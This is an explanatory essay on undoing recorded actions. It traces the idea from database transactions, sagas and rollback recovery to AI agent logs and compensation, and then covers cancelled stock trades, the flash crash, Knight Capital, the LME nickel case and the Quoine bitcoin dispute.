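# Undoing harm after the fact: cancelled trades, chargebacks, clawbacks, blockchain forks and the actions of AI agents

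## What it takes to undo a recorded action

A reversal is any later act meant to undo an earlier one. Banks return mistaken payments, stock exchanges cancel trades made at absurd prices, and engineers copy deleted files back from a backup. Some reversals, called restoration, put things back exactly as they were before the action. Others, called compensation, leave the original effect in place and offset it with something else, such as a refund or damages. The two can look alike when the loss is a sum of money. The difference is clear when strangers have read someone's medical file, because a court can award the patient money but can't make the strangers forget what they read.

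Reversal has become a practical question for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things such as edit files, send messages or make payments. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, found that what a person can stop or undo depends on how the agent is set up as well as on the model inside it. A user who approves every step can halt a bad plan after the first mistake, while one who reads a report at the end of a long job finds the mistakes only after the agent has made them.

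That user has to rely on the action log, a record of what an agent or system did, in order and with times. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) says the log should cover tool calls, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries, approvals and handovers between agents. The paper distinguishes actions that appear in the log from actions that an investigator can reconstruct from it. In its example, an agent calls a database, and the log records the call but not the query or the data that came back. An investigator can't use that log to work out what the agent saw or changed, even though no entry is missing. The paper also ranks a log higher if cryptographic fingerprints link its entries, so that altering one entry breaks the links after it.

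### Three conditions for exact restoration

Even a very good log does not undo anything. Under the conditions that Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set out in *Can You Undo It?*, exact restoration is possible only if:

1. someone recorded the earlier state in full;
2. whoever is undoing the action already has the authority and the means to write that state back, without waiting for another person;
3. no outsider has seen the change, received it or acted on it.

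A log may not contain the earlier state needed to undo an action. An entry showing that an agent deleted a contract at 14:02 does not include the contract. Even a complete log may not be enough. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong address, the log can hold the whole message, the address and the time, but the company can delete only the copy in its own outbox. It has no access to the recipient's mailbox, and even with access it could not take back what the recipient had already read.

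Nobody can erase what an outsider has learned, so missing authority is usually the milder problem, because someone else may have it. Suppose an agent uses temporary administrator rights to remove forty employees from a shared folder, and the rights then expire. The agent can no longer restore their access, but a human administrator can, perhaps within the hour, because the log lists all forty names. If nobody needed the folder in the meantime, the reversal is effectively exact.

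### Real actions

Database engineers worked out most of this decades before AI agents existed, because their machines sometimes crashed in the middle of a job. Jim Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) describes a transaction as a group of operations that either all take effect or have no effect. Moving $100 between two accounts means changing both balances, and a crash between the two changes would make the money vanish. One remedy is a log in which each entry records the transaction, the time, the type of operation, the object, and the object's old and new values. To undo an unfinished transaction, the system goes back through its entries and reverses each change.

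Gray compared this log to the string that Theseus unwound on his way into the Labyrinth. Following the string back undid his journey in, but not his killing of the Minotaur.

The joke illustrates the paper's main distinction, which is between "protected" and "real" actions. Ordinary changes to a database are protected actions, which the system can and must undo if the transaction fails. Nobody can undo a real action once it has happened. Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, he also gave the example of drilling a hole in a piece of metal.

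Since no system can take a real action back, Gray's design postpones it. The system writes the intended action into the log and carries it out only when the transaction commits, or becomes permanent. A cash machine built this way settles the bookkeeping before it dispenses any notes. After the commit, only a further transaction can alter the result. For example, an employer who has underpaid someone makes a second payment for the difference. Gray called this a compensating transaction. He derived the idea of a transaction from contract law, where the parties adjust a bad deal through further transactions, including legal redress. He noted that accountants likewise never alter an entry in the books but annotate the error and add a new entry to correct it.

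His design also guards against other people relying on a change too early. If a second transaction reads what the first has written, undoing the first means undoing the second as well, and the second may already have committed. Gray's design therefore hides a transaction's changes from all others until it commits. This uses software to enforce the condition about outsiders, and it works as long as everyone who might read the changes is inside the same system and the wait is short.

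### Sagas and compensating steps

Gray described a case in which a recorded action can't simply be erased. A travel agent books flights with an airline, a car with a rental firm and rooms with a hotel, and then the customer cancels the trip. The customer thinks of the trip as one transaction, but the airline has already completed its own transaction for the seat. The travel agent can't erase that transaction and can only ask for a cancellation. The airline also couldn't hide or freeze its seats for days while the customer decided.

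*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes a general method for undoing steps that have already been committed. A saga is a long job split into smaller transactions, T1 to Tn, each of which commits as soon as it finishes so that other users can carry on. The programmer pairs each step that might need undoing with a compensating step, such as C1 for T1. The system guarantees that either all the steps run, or the job stops after some step Tj and the compensating steps run in reverse order, from Cj back to C1. For example, if a program books a flight (T1) and a hotel (T2) but fails to book a car (T3), the system cancels the hotel (C2) and then the flight (C1).

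A compensating step undoes the effect of the original step but need not return the database to its earlier state, because other people may have made legitimate changes since. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of a count of reserved seats on a flight. A saga reserves a seat, raising the count from 100 to 101, and another customer's reservation then raises it to 102. Resetting the count to 100 would erase the other customer's reservation, so the compensating step must subtract one instead, leaving 101.

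Garcia-Molina and Salem concede that a transaction which fires a missile may have no compensating step. For a letter already in the post they suggest a second letter explaining the problem, and for a printed cheque a message telling the bank to stop payment. The compensating step can itself fail, because of a bug or a missing file, and the system can then neither finish the job nor cancel it. The programmer can supply a second version of the step in advance, or a person can repair it manually, which Garcia-Molina and Salem call inelegant but practical. Gray had made a similar suggestion six years earlier. As a last resort, he wrote, the compensating step could ask a person to take over, with the words "Help, I can't handle this".

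*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies the method to AI agents. Its software logs each tool call as pending before running it, then marks it as completed or failed. When an error triggers a rollback, the software works backwards through the log, looks up a compensating action for each call, and fills in the details from the original call's inputs and outputs. If it finds no compensating action, it treats the tool as having had no side effects. This is reasonable for a tool that only reads data, but if the developer of a payment tool forgot to supply a refund step, the rollback would finish without refunding the payment.

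Sagas were designed for jobs that fail partway, which limits their use for undoing agents' mistakes. If every step succeeds, no compensating step runs, even if the whole job was a mistake. A payment to the wrong person can go through without an error, so somebody has to notice it and ask for the money back.

### The output commit problem

Related work dealt with long computations spread over several machines. Each machine saves its state from time to time as a checkpoint, and after a crash it restarts from the last one. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes how rolling back one machine can force others to roll back if they have exchanged messages. If the sender of a message goes back to a point before sending it, the receiver must go back to a point before receiving it. Otherwise, the record will show the arrival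 of a message that was never sent. The receiver's rollback can force a third, and in the worst case, known as the domino effect, every machine returns to the start.

A computer system can return to an earlier state, but it cannot undo output it has already released. A printer cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine cannot retrieve the notes it has given a customer. Before releasing any output, the system must therefore make sure that it can always recover the state that produced the output. Engineers call this the output commit problem. Solving it delays output, because the system must first save the information it needs to recover that state.

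*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents. An agent's context, the accumulated instructions and results that the model works from, is only data, so an operator can always cut it back to an earlier point. The agent's changes to the outside world can be only partly reversed. Restoring an agent's checkpoint does not undo its external effects, which *ACRFence* (2026) identifies as the output commit problem in a new setting.

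Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also make things worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the agent may send a slightly different version of an earlier request, which the server then treats as new. An agent restored to the moment before it paid an invoice might pay it twice. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) sensibly concludes that designers should describe an undo by its consequences as well as its command, since reverting a file on one's own machine does not retract a release.

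### A mistaken transfer

In an invented example, an AI agent pays a small company's bills. At 10:00 on a Monday, it sends $5,000 to the wrong person, Ben. The company's balance falls from $20,000 to $15,000, and Ben's rises from $200 to $5,200. The bank lets the payer cancel a transfer for ten minutes, and Ben cannot spend the $5,000 until that period ends. The agent's log records the time, the amount and both accounts.

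If an employee spots the error at 10:01, the bank moves the $5,000 from Ben's account back to the company's, returning the balances to $200 and $20,000. It can do this because it has the record and the authority, and the money is still in Ben's account. Ben may have seen the deposit on his phone, which would break the condition about outsiders if read strictly, but he has done nothing because of it, so this is restoration for practical purposes.

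At 10:10 the transfer reaches finality, the point after which a transaction can no longer be reversed under the rules that govern it. The ten minutes before that are the reversal window, the time after an action when it can still be reversed. After finality, the bank can no longer cancel the transfer, but Ben can still choose to send the money back, and a court might order him to.

Suppose that nobody notices until Tuesday morning. Ben has spent $3,000 on a holiday that he cannot cancel, and his account holds $2,200. If he cooperates and keeps only his original $200, he can return $2,000 straight away. The other $3,000 has to come from Ben's future wages, the company's own funds, an insurer, or the firm that supplied the agent. The log is still as accurate as it was on Monday, but it does not settle the argument over who should pay this compensation.

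After a month, Ben has given the remaining $2,000 to his sister Carla, and his balance is $200, the same as before the mistake. Resetting his account to the old balance would change nothing, and the company would still be $5,000 short. It now has to pursue Ben for money he no longer has, or Carla, who did nothing wrong and may have spent her share on rent. The shortfall has also made the company late with one of its own bills, which cost it a $150 fee that it would still have lost even if it recovered all $5,000.

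The deadline in the rules doesn't depend on whether the money has moved. If the bank had let Ben withdraw cash at once, the company might have cancelled in time and found nothing left to recover. The full $5,000 would still be in Ben's account a month later if he had never looked at it, but the bank would still have no power to take it back on its own. The time needed to discover the mistake also counts toward the deadline. A company whose staff read the agent's log only on Friday afternoons would miss almost every ten-minute deadline, however complete the log was.

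## Cancelling mistaken stock trades

A firm that makes an obvious mistake in a trade on an American stock exchange has about half an hour to ask the exchange to cancel it. The exchange may cancel the trade if it is a "clearly erroneous execution", meaning that its price was far enough from the reference price. Traders call a cancelled trade "busted".

Stock trades are easier to undo than most payments because the shares and money don't change hands until the trade settles, which in the US happens one business day after the deal. Until then, the trade is a pair of recorded promises, and cancelling it removes both. The exchange has the record and the authority to cancel the trade, so the usual obstacle is the effect on other people, since the buyer may have resold the shares by the time an official reaches a decision.

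### Who asks and who decides

Each exchange reviews the trades made on it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokers, reviews trades in listed stocks that brokers make off the exchanges. Its rule, *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, closely matches the exchanges' own. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA and the exchanges.

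A brokerage firm must apply to the exchange within 30 minutes of the trade, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* (2011). Only member firms can apply, so an ordinary investor depends on a broker to apply in time. An exchange officer can also open a review without a request. At FINRA this is the normal route, and the officer generally has to act within 30 minutes of learning about the trade or, in extraordinary circumstances, by the start of trading the next day.

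The officer compares the disputed price with a reference price, normally the last sale of the stock on any US market just before the trade. FINRA's rule sets these thresholds for the gap between them:

| Situation | 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. | Other hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reference price up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Above $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
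| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

The daytime column now applies to only a few securities, because since 2022 automatic price limits have done most of its work.

Suppose a stock last sold at $40, and at 6 p.m. somebody sells 1,000 shares at $34. The evening threshold for a $40 stock is 10%, which puts the cutoffs at $36 for sales and $44 for purchases. The sale is 15% below the $40 reference price, so the officer cancels it. The seller keeps the shares and the buyer keeps the $34,000. A sale at $37 would be only 7.5% below the reference price, so it would stand even if the seller could prove that it was a typing error.

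When fewer than five securities are involved, the officer may also consider other factors, such as a system failure or news about the company. A fall to $34 just after a bad earnings report, for example, may not be a mistake. But the percentages measure only price. Bloomberg Law notes that the rules' general definition of an error includes a wrong number of shares. Yet a firm that buys 100,000 shares instead of 1,000 at $40.10 fails the numerical test, as does an automated trader that buys far too many shares at a fair price.

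The threshold also rises with the number of securities involved. For an expensive stock during regular trading hours, it goes from 3% to 30% when twenty or more are involved. FINRA justifies this in its rule by the need for "immediate finality" when a very large number of trades is in doubt, since firms can't manage their risks until they know what they own.

A party that loses can usually appeal, but not against a ruling that FINRA made jointly with an exchange, which is how the regulators handle the largest events. One paragraph of the rule bars appeals over trades that a firm's technical fault let through outside the automatic price limits, but another allows such appeals.

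### Six weeks late

At least once, an exchange has decided to cancel trades after first ruling that the deadline had passed. In June 2010, according to Bloomberg Law, several brokers were mistakenly credited with ten times the correct number of shares of a US Bancorp preferred stock. For three days the shares traded at around $80 instead of around $800. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) announced on 23 July that the trades would stand, because its rule required an officer to act by the next morning at the latest. Four days later it filed a new interpretation of the rule, which treated the three days as a single event, and said it would cancel all the trades.

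FINRA later adopted a similar provision for errors that last several days, but it excludes any trade that has reached its settlement date. Trades now settle one business day after they are made, so FINRA cannot use the provision to cancel Monday's trades on Tuesday, and could not use it to repeat the US Bancorp rescue today.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The most famous cancellations followed the "flash crash", when the prices of many US stocks collapsed and recovered within minutes. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000, according to the final report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. Once genuine offers ran out, orders traded against "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers post as placeholders and never expect anyone to accept.

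The exchanges and FINRA decided that day to cancel only trades priced at least 60% away from the pre-crash price. They cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to the SEC and CFTC staff's preliminary report, as cited by Bloomberg Law. The guideline for events involving five or more securities was then 10%, but officials could choose a higher figure. BATS, one of the exchanges, later told the SEC that the announcement took so long because officials were still deciding on the percentage.

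For a stock worth $40 before the crash, the cutoff was $16. Someone who had sold at $16 got the shares back, but someone who had sold at $17 did not, even though the shares were worth more than twice that minutes later. Traders complained that the cutoff was arbitrary, but any cutoff would have separated two sellers in nearly the same position. The better complaint is that nobody could know the cutoff when deciding whether to trade. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) accepted that the process had not been clear or transparent enough and cited reports that it had added to the confusion.

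The new rules fixed the thresholds for large events at 10% and 30% but left officials some discretion. The investment manager BlackRock and the trading firm CSS pointed out that officials could still choose the reference price and the period under review when twenty or more securities were involved. An exchange's freedom to decide afterwards was also the issue in court after the London Metal Exchange cancelled nickel trades in 2022.

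### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, an error at a trading firm called Knight Capital tested the new rules, with the firm's own money at risk. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new software on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg, and on the eighth server the switch still turned it on. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but years earlier Knight had moved the code that counted the shares already bought or sold. The server therefore kept sending orders.

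In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, covering 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of stock it did not own. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers first tried to reverse the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, but this made the problem worse because those servers began to run Power Peg too.

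The NYSE reviewed trading in about 140 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, where prices had moved at least 30% from the opening price. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, asked for more trades to be cancelled, but the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, refused because the rules adopted after the flash crash did not allow it. Knight lost more than $460 million, needed a rescue by outside investors within days and merged with a rival, Getco, the following year.

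Most of the trades were at prices close to the market. Knight lost money by repeatedly buying at the higher quoted price and selling at the lower one, and by pushing prices against itself. The firms it traded with had little reason to suspect a mistake, and many must have traded again afterwards. Cancelling all the trades would have passed Knight's loss to them. Two years earlier, Knight had urged the SEC to judge erroneous trades by principles instead of numerical thresholds, but it is hard to think of a principle that would have covered 4 million trades at ordinary prices.

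### The case against cancelling

Even a justified cancellation can hurt someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose the buyer in the earlier sale at $34 is a dealer who buys 10,000 shares and resells them a minute later at $39, expecting a profit of $50,000. The officer then cancels the dealer's purchase, but the resale stands because $39 is only 2.5% below the reference price. The dealer now owes 10,000 shares that it doesn't have. If the price is back at $40, the dealer must pay $400,000 for shares it sold for $390,000, so it loses $10,000 while the person who mistyped the price loses nothing.

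Getco, Newedge, BlackRock and Knight raised this danger in their comments to the SEC in 2010. Getco added that it is worst in a turbulent market, where some firms stop trading until they know which positions they hold. The threat of cancellation gives buyers a reason to stay away during a crash, when they are needed.

The four firms wanted officials to let the trade stand but adjust its price. In the example, officials would raise the price from $34 to $36, the edge of the permitted range. The dealer would in effect pay the seller $2 a share in compensation, and the seller would bear the remaining $4 a share of the original mistake. The dealer would still have the shares it had resold, so the later sale would be safe, and it would make a profit of $30,000.

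The SEC called the new rules a first step and promised to keep studying alternatives. It also defended cancellation by saying that officials use it only when the price is so far off that both parties should have suspected an error. That argument is fair when a professional buys a $40 stock for $34 on a quiet evening, but it is less convincing for 6 May 2010, when prices were falling everywhere and a buyer could not easily tell a mistake from a panic.

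Another objection is that firms will check their orders less carefully if they can have bad trades cancelled. In June 2010, Nasdaq disclosed settlements with 20 firms, each fined $10,000, over weak controls against erroneous orders and frivolous requests for cancellation. It relied on a 2004 notice that firms should not treat cancellation as a substitute for proper systems.

Cancellation is a narrow remedy. It covers only gross price errors that someone reports almost at once, and the firm bears the losses from its other mistakes. In late 2010 the SEC also adopted a rule that made brokers responsible for controls to stop erroneous orders before they reach the market. It fined Knight $12 million for breaking that rule, much less than the firm had already lost on the trades that were not cancelled.

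### Price bands

Wellington, another investment manager, had told the SEC in 2010 that markets should prevent erroneous trades instead of cancelling them afterwards. The exchanges began to do so in 2013 with a system called Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks trades outside a price band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. A stock trading at $20 might have a band from $18 to $22. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. The band moves with the market, so a stock can still fall a long way, but not instantly.

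For nine years the bands and the cancellation rules overlapped. A large company's stock at $60 might have a 5% band and a 3% cancellation threshold, so a trade 4% away from the last sale could go through and then be cancelled. FINRA (2022) proposed ending this overlap in regular hours, and the exchanges proposed matching amendments. FINRA argued that preventing a bad trade could be considered better protection than cancelling one. The bands, like the delayed payout in Gray's cash machine, act before there is anything to undo. Since October 2022, trades inside the bands between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m. have stood, with a few exceptions.

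Officials can still review trades in securities that have no bands, such as warrants, and trades in the opening auction. They can also act when a technical fault lets a trade through or when the band is in the wrong place. FINRA gives the example of a company that spins off a subsidiary worth $10 a share. Traders confuse it with the parent, and it opens at $50. The system then sets its band around $50, which allows trading to continue near the wrong price. An officer can use $10 as the reference price instead and cancel the trades.

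The exchanges and FINRA, which jointly run the system, concluded in the *LULD 2025 Annual Report* that the bands needed no further adjustment. But bands would not have prevented most of Knight's loss, because they too depend only on price.

### Berkshire Hathaway and Blue Ocean

The bands failed on 3 June 2024, after a faulty software update at the Consolidated Tape Association, which publishes the shared price data for NYSE-listed stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, worth more than $600,000 each, traded at $185.10. The NYSE cancelled every trade made in them at or below $603,718.30 during the roughly one-minute fault and allowed no appeal.

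The NYSE refused Interactive Brokers' request to cancel the mistaken trades that followed. The broker's customers had seen the $185 price and, while trading was halted, placed buy orders with no price limit. When trading resumed, the orders went through at prices of up to $741,971. Interactive Brokers took over many of the trades from its customers and reported a loss of about $48 million.

Two months later, a larger group of investors lost their trades. Blue Ocean, a private venue for trading US stocks overnight, broke down under heavy volume during the worldwide sell-off of 5 August 2024. Because of the breakdown, it cancelled trades it had already confirmed, regardless of their price. In South Korea, where it is daytime during the American night, this affected about 90,000 accounts and trades worth some 630 billion won, roughly $460 million. Investors who believed they had sold in a falling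 market found that they still owned the shares.

### Trading through the night

Overnight trading made up only 0.8% of US volume in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.1% in 2021, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and other exchanges scheduled their own overnight sessions, running from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., to start on Sunday 6 December 2026. These sessions leave the market closed for only one hour each working day.

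A rule filing by FINRA (2026) extends the hours of the facilities through which brokers report trades made away from the exchanges. It does not amend Rule 11892, which already covers any trade outside regular hours. Under the SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), Nasdaq likewise keeps its existing cancellation rules at night, with staff on duty to handle requests. During those hours, it accepts only orders with a price limit. It rejects sell orders priced below the best bid, and buy orders priced above the best offer, by more than 10% or 50 cents, whichever is greater.

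The exchanges are also adding overnight price bands, which the SEC (2026) approved for introduction in phases. The News International's *Wall Street goes 23/5 from Dec 6* (2026) describes them as fixed bands of 20%, based on the 4 p.m. closing price and the last sale as of 7:30 p.m. The system rejects orders outside the band without pausing trading.

At night, then, Nasdaq can again accept an order that leads to a trade far enough from the last sale to be cancelled. Suppose a stock closed at $40 and last sold at $40, which gives a band from $32 to $48. At 2 a.m. few buyers are awake and the best bid is $34. A program offers shares at that price. The order is inside the band and matches the best bid, so Nasdaq accepts it and the trade goes through. The price is also 15% below the last sale, which is enough for cancellation. But the firm has only until 2:30 a.m. to ask, and if its staff don't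 read the program's log until later that morning, they will have to rely on a Nasdaq officer having already noticed the trade.

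## Cancelled trades that went to court: nickel and bitcoin

On 8 March 2022, the London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled a whole morning's trading in nickel. Five years earlier, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore had reversed 13 overnight trades made at about 250 times the market price. Traders who lost money sued both exchanges. Neither exchange relied on numerical thresholds like those for US stocks, so the judges had to decide whether much looser wording allowed the cancellations. The LME won and the Singapore exchange lost, even though the Singapore trades were the more obvious mistake.

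### The nickel spike

In the days before the crisis, a tonne of nickel for delivery in three months cost between $27,000 and $29,000. On Monday 7 March, as traders worried that sanctions on Russia would cut supplies, it closed at $48,078. The price doubled in the early hours of Tuesday, reaching $101,365 at 6:08 a.m., according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2024).

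Investigators later traced the spike to a short squeeze. Several firms, including the Chinese metals company Tsingshan, had short positions, meaning they had agreed to sell nickel later at a fixed price and would lose money if the price rose. As the price climbed, they rushed to buy nickel to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further.

The danger to the exchange came from its sister company, LME Clear, which stands between every buyer and seller and guarantees their trades. It collects collateral, or margin, from its member firms and asks for more when prices move against them. A member that has agreed to sell 1,000 tonnes at $30,000 a tonne faces a loss of $18 million if the market price rises to $48,000, and $50 million if it reaches $80,000. LME Clear needs collateral for most of that loss, often within an hour.

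At 7:24 a.m. on Tuesday, LME Clear's head of market risk calculated that members would have to pay another $19.75 billion in margin by 9:00. Monday's margin calls had set a record at about $7 billion, and three members had paid late. LME Clear now expected at least five to default. It would then have to take over their short positions and buy nickel to close them, which would raise the price and bankrupt more members. Its chief executive, Adrian Farnham, called this a "death spiral".

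The LME suspended nickel trading at 8:15. At 9:00 its chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, met Farnham and more than 20 other executives online, and they discussed four options:

1. let the morning's trades stand and collect margin at the morning's prices;
2. let them stand but collect margin at Monday's closing price, which would require only $570 million;
3. let them stand at adjusted prices;
4. cancel them.

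The first option risked the death spiral. Farnham refused the second because LME Clear would have guaranteed trades at up to $100,000 a tonne with collateral based on a price of $48,000. Four firms had urged American regulators to adopt the third in 2010, but the executives thought it unfair to hold people to prices they might never have accepted.

Cancellation was the remaining option. Nobody at the meeting could say when trading had become disorderly, so Chamberlain went back to Monday's close, the "last known good state", and cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, much as engineers restore a crashed computer from a checkpoint. Both methods also undo valid work, and here the cancellation removed trades made before the price became absurd. The LME announced the cancellation at 12:05 p.m. The cancelled trades were worth an estimated $12 billion, according to *Court of Appeal upholds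 dismissal of claims for nickel trading losses* (2024), a summary by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

Firms that had bought at the extreme prices no longer had to pay them, and members with short positions did not have to meet the huge margin call. Tsingshan had faced exposure of billions of dollars, according to City AM's *London Metal Exchange looks to ‘strengthen’ its position after winning nickel case*. The market stayed closed until 16 March, by which time Tsingshan's banks had agreed to support the company.

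The sellers lost their legal challenge. Elliott, an American hedge fund, had bought options in 2021 that let it buy nickel at $23,000 to $27,000, and it had spent the morning selling nickel at several times that price. It put its lost profit at $456 million. Jane Street, a trading firm, claimed about $15 million, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*.

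### Why the cancellation was lawful

Jane Street said it sued because traders should be able to rely on trades made in good faith (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*). The judges had to decide whether the LME had the power to cancel the trades, followed a fair procedure and acted rationally, not whether cancelling was the best choice. Winning on those points alone would not have brought the traders any money, because English law shields exchanges from damages for regulatory decisions unless they act in bad faith or breach human rights. Nobody alleged bad faith, so the traders also had to show that the LME had violated their right to their possessions.

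The High Court's *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2023) rejected both claims. Only Elliott appealed, and it lost again in October 2024.

Under the LME's rule, "the Exchange may cancel, vary or correct any Agreed Trade or Contract" where it considers this appropriate. The rule came from European legislation that requires exchanges to have this power for exceptional cases, and both sides accepted that the LME could use it only then. Elliott argued that the LME could cancel only after a technical malfunction and under a published policy. The Court of Appeal said those limits applied to automated trading on the LME's electronic platform, which Elliott had not used. It also said that defining exceptional cases in advance might be undesirable.

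Elliott also complained that the LME never asked for its views, although worried members had been telephoning Chamberlain that morning. The court accepted that fairness normally requires a hearing, but said this decision couldn't wait because trading in other metals was continuing and LME Clear might not have enough collateral. The 8:15 notice had also warned that the LME might reverse the morning's trades, and Elliott could not point to any comment it would have made that would have changed the result.

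Both courts rejected Elliott's property claim, but for different reasons. Elliott's trades were still going through an administrative matching process when the LME cancelled them, and the High Court held that they were not yet possessions. The Court of Appeal thought that they were, because they had a clear economic value and nobody had the right to back out, but it rejected the claim because Elliott's rights had been subject to the power to cancel from the start. The High Court had rejected Jane Street's claim on similar grounds; its trades had completed the matching process.

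### The regulator's fine

When Chamberlain cancelled the trades, he did not know that his own staff had switched off a safeguard. The LME's price bands served only to catch typing errors, and a member could trade outside them by confirming that the price was intentional. At about 4:49 a.m., with nickel at around $60,000, the operations team suspended the bands because the trades outside them were genuine. The court held that knowing this could not sensibly have changed Chamberlain's decision.

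The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, took the matter more seriously. According to the trade publication FOW (2025), the FCA found that only fairly junior staff were on duty, that they did not alert senior managers, and that disabling the bands let the price rise much faster than it otherwise could have. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) set the fine at £9,245,900, after a 30% discount for settling early. This was the FCA's first enforcement action against a recognised exchange.

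The fine was less than 3% of the profit that Elliott said it had lost, and it did not compensate any trader. An exchange can therefore make a crisis worse through poor controls, lawfully cancel the resulting trades and leave the cost with the traders who would have profited from them.

The LME has since limited each day's price movement to 15% from the previous close. If that limit had applied from Monday 7 March, nickel could not have traded above about $38,200 on the Tuesday. According to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025), the LME pointed out that the FCA had not found that the exchange's controls could have prevented the underlying disorder. That is fair, since a price limit doesn't remove anyone's short position, but the limit would have given the executives days to act instead of hours.

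### Thirteen trades in Singapore

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that made these offers. The program could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing orders for ether and bitcoin. The remaining orders ran out over the next six days, according to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

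With so few orders left, Quoine's software calculated that two customers might not be able to repay ether they had borrowed, so it bought ether for them at the best price on offer. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. When it found too few, it used a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, while the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

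The two customers paid 3,092 bitcoin, far more than they had, for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and restored the balances, which was easy because it kept the ledger. B2C2 then sued for breach of contract.

Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible", but Quoine relied on a risk statement posted on its website four weeks before the trades, which said it might cancel a trade made at an "aberrant value". The Singapore International Commercial Court rejected this defence in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), as did the appeal judges, because Quoine had not told customers that the statement changed their contract. The appeal judges added that the clause would not have helped anyway, because it covered prices that the exchange's system had got wrong, and B2C2's program had placed orders at exactly the price B2C2 had given it. They also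 refused to read an unwritten power to cancel into a contract that called trades irreversible.

### What the programmer knew

Quoine's other main defence was mistake. A contract normally binds someone who agrees to it by mistake, because the other side is entitled to rely on the agreement. It doesn't if the other side knows about the mistake and takes advantage of it. For example, if a seller quotes a price per pound but means per piece, a buyer who realises this cannot hold the seller to it.

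In Singapore, the exception has two versions. Under the common law, the contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other actually knew about the mistake. Under equity, a more flexible body of law, a court can set the contract aside if the other side should have known about it and behaved unconscionably.

Neither version fits a sale between two programs, because nobody on either side knew about the trades until afterwards. The Singapore Court of Appeal decided, by four votes to one, to look at the programmer's state of mind. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to profit from that. It also counted anything that he or the person running the program learned before the trade.

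B2C2's programmer was one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The trial judge found that he had included the preset price mainly to keep the program running and to protect the firm in an unusual market. Boonen thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price, and had not considered in detail how it might happen. He knew nothing of the fault at Quoine until after the trades, so the defence failed. The majority added that the customers' mistake was to assume that Quoine's exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about the price as a term of the contract.

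After the trial, the legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik objected that a programmer can't know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The majority answered that the programmer need only foresee the type of mistake. But this test still favours a programmer who gives little thought to what might go wrong. Boonen was vague about when his price might apply, which helped B2C2. Had he written down "this will only ever catch errors", he would have given Quoine its best evidence.

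Jonathan Mance, a retired British judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Mance thought the answer was clear because Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority had disregarded the email because Boonen sent it after the trades. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have let Quoine set the trades aside under equity, which can protect an innocent third party who has bought the bitcoin in the meantime.

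Mance's test comes closer to what most people would consider fair. The majority's test offers more certainty, because traders who choose to let programs make their contracts know that nobody will review the prices afterwards.

### Power, reliance and remedy

The wording of the rules mattered more than the size of the error. Desperate buyers really did agree to buy nickel at $100,000, but the LME could still cancel the trades because its rule covered any trade in an exceptional case. Quoine's error was much clearer and it had full control of the ledger, but it had promised not to use that control.

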